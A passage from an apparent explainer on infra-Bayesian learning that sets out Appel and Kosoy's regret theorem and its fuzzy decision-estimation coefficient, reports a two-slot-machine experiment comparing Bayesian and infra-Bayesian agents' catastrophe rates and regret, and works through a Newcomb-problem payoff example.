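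The second part of the algorithm chooses a probability for each action and draws an action at random. If a model's promised reward is higher than the agent currently expects to earn, the probabilities should either bring the agent close to that reward or favour actions that would show the model to be false. The algorithm balances these aims by minimizing the worst shortfall from the promised reward among models that its actions would barely distinguish from the forecast. Appel and Kosoy call a version of this shortfall the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), where ε limits how distinguishable the models can be from the forecast.

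Their main theorem says that regret over T rounds is at most

2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

where β bounds the market's total inaccuracy, α bounds its total overestimation, and δ is the probability that a bound fails. If dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows roughly like √T and the average loss per round tends to zero. They also prove a partial converse. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below a fixed power of T smaller than T itself.

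The theorem assumes that at least one model in the class is true. This is much weaker than assuming the agent has an exact description of its environment, since a true model may leave most of the environment unspecified. The basic market also requires finitely many models and outcomes, though Appel and Kosoy extend it to some infinite classes. They don't claim that the algorithm is computationally efficient.

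A true model must stay true after every possible history. If one action could ruin all later rounds, a model that promised a good reward in every round would be false, and the remaining models might guarantee little. Within a single round, however, worst-case reasoning can discourage dangerous experiments. Aryal and colleagues tested this with a simpler infra-Bayesian agent and two slot machines, where in some worlds the better machine had a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds had this trap, a Bayesian agent that believed only 1% did had a catastrophe rate of 65%, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

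The models in the theorem also tie outcomes to the action, not to the probability with which the agent takes it. In the Newcomb problem with the agent's own inductor, a true model must therefore allow every payoff from 0.005 to 0.105 for taking the 5, and from 0.010 to 0.110 for taking the 10. The most an agent can guarantee is 0.010, by always taking the 10.
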